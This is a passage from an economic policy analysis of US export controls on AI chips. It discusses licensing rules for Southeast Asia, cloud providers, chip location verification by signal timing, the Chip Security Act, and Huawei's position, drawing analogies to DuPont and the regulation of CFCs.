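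A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt as long as the exporter reports the shipments. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says these reports are due monthly. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, describes the result as a two-tier system in which Amazon, Microsoft and Google can stock a data centre in Singapore without a licence, while a local company has to apply to Washington for one.

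That large commercial advantage closely matches the theory of raising rivals' costs. American cloud companies have some paperwork, while their local competitors risk not getting chips at all. The exemption does not seem to let the Americans rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies from those data centres, since the limit on Chinese customers applies worldwide. The Americans would gain from other customers in the region who can no longer get enough computing from a local supplier.

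The first signs are consistent with this, though the evidence covers only a few weeks. The price of renting a B300, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). Some of that fall may have come before the rule. The head of Liquid Compute, a price-index company, said Asian data centres had spare capacity and were "trying to broker it into the US" (Stan, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*, 2026). If they succeed, American AI developers will get more computing at a lower price. Nvidia may lose some business, at least for a while. It told partners in the region that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*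 (2026).

Of the Chinese laboratories in the news reports, Moonshot has the most to lose. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it rents its training compute and prefers foreign providers. Kratsios had said in July that it used Nvidia servers in Thailand. People familiar with the company told Reuters that Moonshot releases a major model about every six months and expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely. In that case, its next model, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027.

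This is a forecast by unnamed people about a complete cut-off, and the rule only requires licences. Moonshot might also find computing power in China or hide behind an intermediary. Even so, a delay of six months per model would be much larger than the demonstrated effect of most American controls, and it suggests that renting had become a very good substitute for buying.

Cloud companies come closer to DuPont's position than the AI developers do. They sell a replacement for the controlled chips, they profit when governments restrict those chips, and they can show that a limit is workable because they know who their customers are and how much computing each one uses. A customer can still hide behind a shell company, and Garekar notes that data centres in Singapore will have to check the indirect owners of their clients. But most cloud companies buy the controlled chips rather than make them.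 Google and Amazon also make chips, on a smaller scale than Nvidia, but their support for a limit would not lead Nvidia to support it. The November rule also weakens the comparison, because DuPont could sell its replacement to the same customers who had bought CFCs, whereas a cloud company now needs a licence to sell its replacement to customers who had bought the chips.

### Chips that report where they are

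Nvidia itself might have a replacement to sell if governments would accept a chip that can show it has not gone to China. The basic technique is simple. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key that only that chip holds, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so

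greatest possible distance = 300 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can't make the chip look closer than it is, only further away, by delaying its reply.

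A fast reply therefore shows that the chip is outside China, provided that nobody has extracted the key. A slow reply shows very little, because the network may just be busy. If there is no reply, the chip may be in China or just in storage. The check also does not show who is using the chip. The *New York Times* reported that a company called Speedmatrix was running Nvidia chips in Johor on behalf of Alibaba, according to The Business Times. Those chips were where they were supposed to be, so they would have passed the check. Location checks deal with smuggling, but a government that also wants to stop Chinese companies renting chips abroad needs the cloud companies' customer records.

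Nvidia has most of what it needs for this. Its Fleet Intelligence software, announced in December 2025, monitors the chips in a data centre and can estimate their location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. Installation was optional at first, so customers with something to hide could decline it. The requirement to install it, which Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026, applies to "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) based outside the United States. EconoTimes reports that the programme will cover more than 100,000 chips. That is only about 3% of the Blackwell chips that Nvidia shipped in their first year, but a programme aimed at the riskiest customers doesn't need to cover most chips.

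The Chip Security Act, one of the three export measures headed for the annual defence bill, would make a voluntary practice compulsory. Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) quotes Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, who thinks President Trump will have to sign almost anything in that bill because he wants the defence money. Faisal reports that Warren said at the December hearing that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

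The text is less strict than that. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. It would make the Commerce Department require, within a year of enactment, a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips that allows reliable checks for diversion, as far as is practicable. Timed signals are one of about four permitted mechanisms, and occasional inspections of the data centre are another. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that the inspections need only be "periodic", so an operator could know when to expect them and move things around beforehand. Such inspections would be a poor substitute for a signal from the chip. How strict the act is in practice will depend on which mechanism the department chooses.

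That choice depends partly on what Nvidia tells officials is possible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Foster has an interest in saying so and admits the company put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Still, his account fits what Fleet Intelligence can apparently do already.

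Before 1986, DuPont kept its knowledge of the CFC market to itself while its industry alliance warned of the costs of regulation. If Foster is right, Nvidia has been doing roughly the same. DuPont became useful to governments once it said publicly what it thought was possible, and Nvidia could do that now with little technical difficulty.

### Would buyers trust such a chip, or pay more for it?

Nvidia says it worries that buyers will see a chip that reports to an American company as a security risk. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the H20 had a backdoor, a hidden way to access or control the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. A few days later Nvidia's chief security officer published a denial and argued against building any such feature, saying hackers would eventually find and use it.

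The argument is strong against a "kill switch", which lets someone turn off a chip remotely, but weaker against a location check, which only requires the chip to respond to a timed query and gives nobody control over it. Buyers may still not be reassured, because they can't easily confirm that the chip does nothing else, and a later software update could add other functions. The American order of June 2026, which cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models, gave buyers another reason to think that Washington would use any control it had over their chips.

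Chinese distrust matters less than it seems to for the most advanced chips, since China is not supposed to get them anyway. Nvidia could lose sales of the H200 and similar chips, though Beijing was already holding those sales back. The reaction of buyers in Malaysia, India or the Gulf matters much more. They have few good alternatives now, because Huawei cannot make enough chips even for its home market. Buyers who dislike the tracking will probably complain but accept it, though that may change once Huawei has chips to export.

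It is harder to see why anyone would pay extra for the feature itself. A chip that reports its location is no faster than one that doesn't, so the buyer gets the same computing with an added nuisance. The value would have to come from the licence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a data centre in Malaysia expects a profit of $10,000 on each chip after paying for it, and has a 40% chance of getting a licence. Its expected profit is $4,000. If a location check raised the chance to 80%, the expected profit would be $8,000, and the operator could pay Nvidia up to $5,000 more for each chip and still be no worse off:

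80% × ($10,000 − $5,000) = $4,000

Nvidia would gain even without raising the price, because it would sell twice as many chips to such customers. Since the November rule, most buyers in five countries need licences that they did not need before, and this feature could help to reopen that market. Washington has not promised easier licences in return, and Nvidia has presented Fleet Intelligence as part of its compliance programme, without suggesting that it is worth more money. If Washington made that promise, Nvidia would have a commercial reason to want strict checks.

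A legal requirement would probably remove most of the extra price, since every American chip would then have the feature. The requirement could still favour Nvidia slightly over AMD and smaller designers, because Nvidia has already developed its software and can spread the cost over far more chips. Salop and Scheffman's point about compulsory product standards applies here.

None of this would reopen the Chinese market. HFC-134a was a true replacement for CFCs because it did the same job without destroying ozone. But a Blackwell chip that accurately reports its location in Shanghai is just as useful to a Chinese laboratory as one that doesn't report its location. Chips with the feature can replace unmonitored ones in countries where Washington fears smuggling, but that market is worth less than the $50 billion a year that Huang has said the Chinese market is worth.

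Nvidia therefore comes closest to DuPont in its ability to support a control. It is the leading producer and could show better than any other firm that checking chips is workable. But it could sell only a partial replacement, so its commercial motive is much weaker than DuPont's was. A government could strengthen that motive by tying licences to location checks, just as limits on CFCs gave DuPont's replacements a market.

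### Huawei

Huawei gains most directly from American chip controls, because they protect its home market from Nvidia. EconoTimes reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, compared the situation to 5G, the mobile network technology of which Huawei became a leading supplier, in prepared remarks for two House committees on 1 December.

Huawei is a leading producer in China and sells the substitute, but it gains only if it stays outside the control. A club that bound Huawei would have to stop it from selling to Chinese customers, and neither Huawei nor Beijing would agree to that. Huawei's position is closer to KWU's in Brazil than to DuPont's, since it profits from the restrictions other governments place on their own companies.

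Controls on chipmaking machines make it harder for Huawei to supply the customers that chip controls bring it, because the factories that make its chips still rely on ASML's older machines. If Washington and its allies restrict chips but leave gaps in the rules on machines, they give Huawei customers and the means to supply them.
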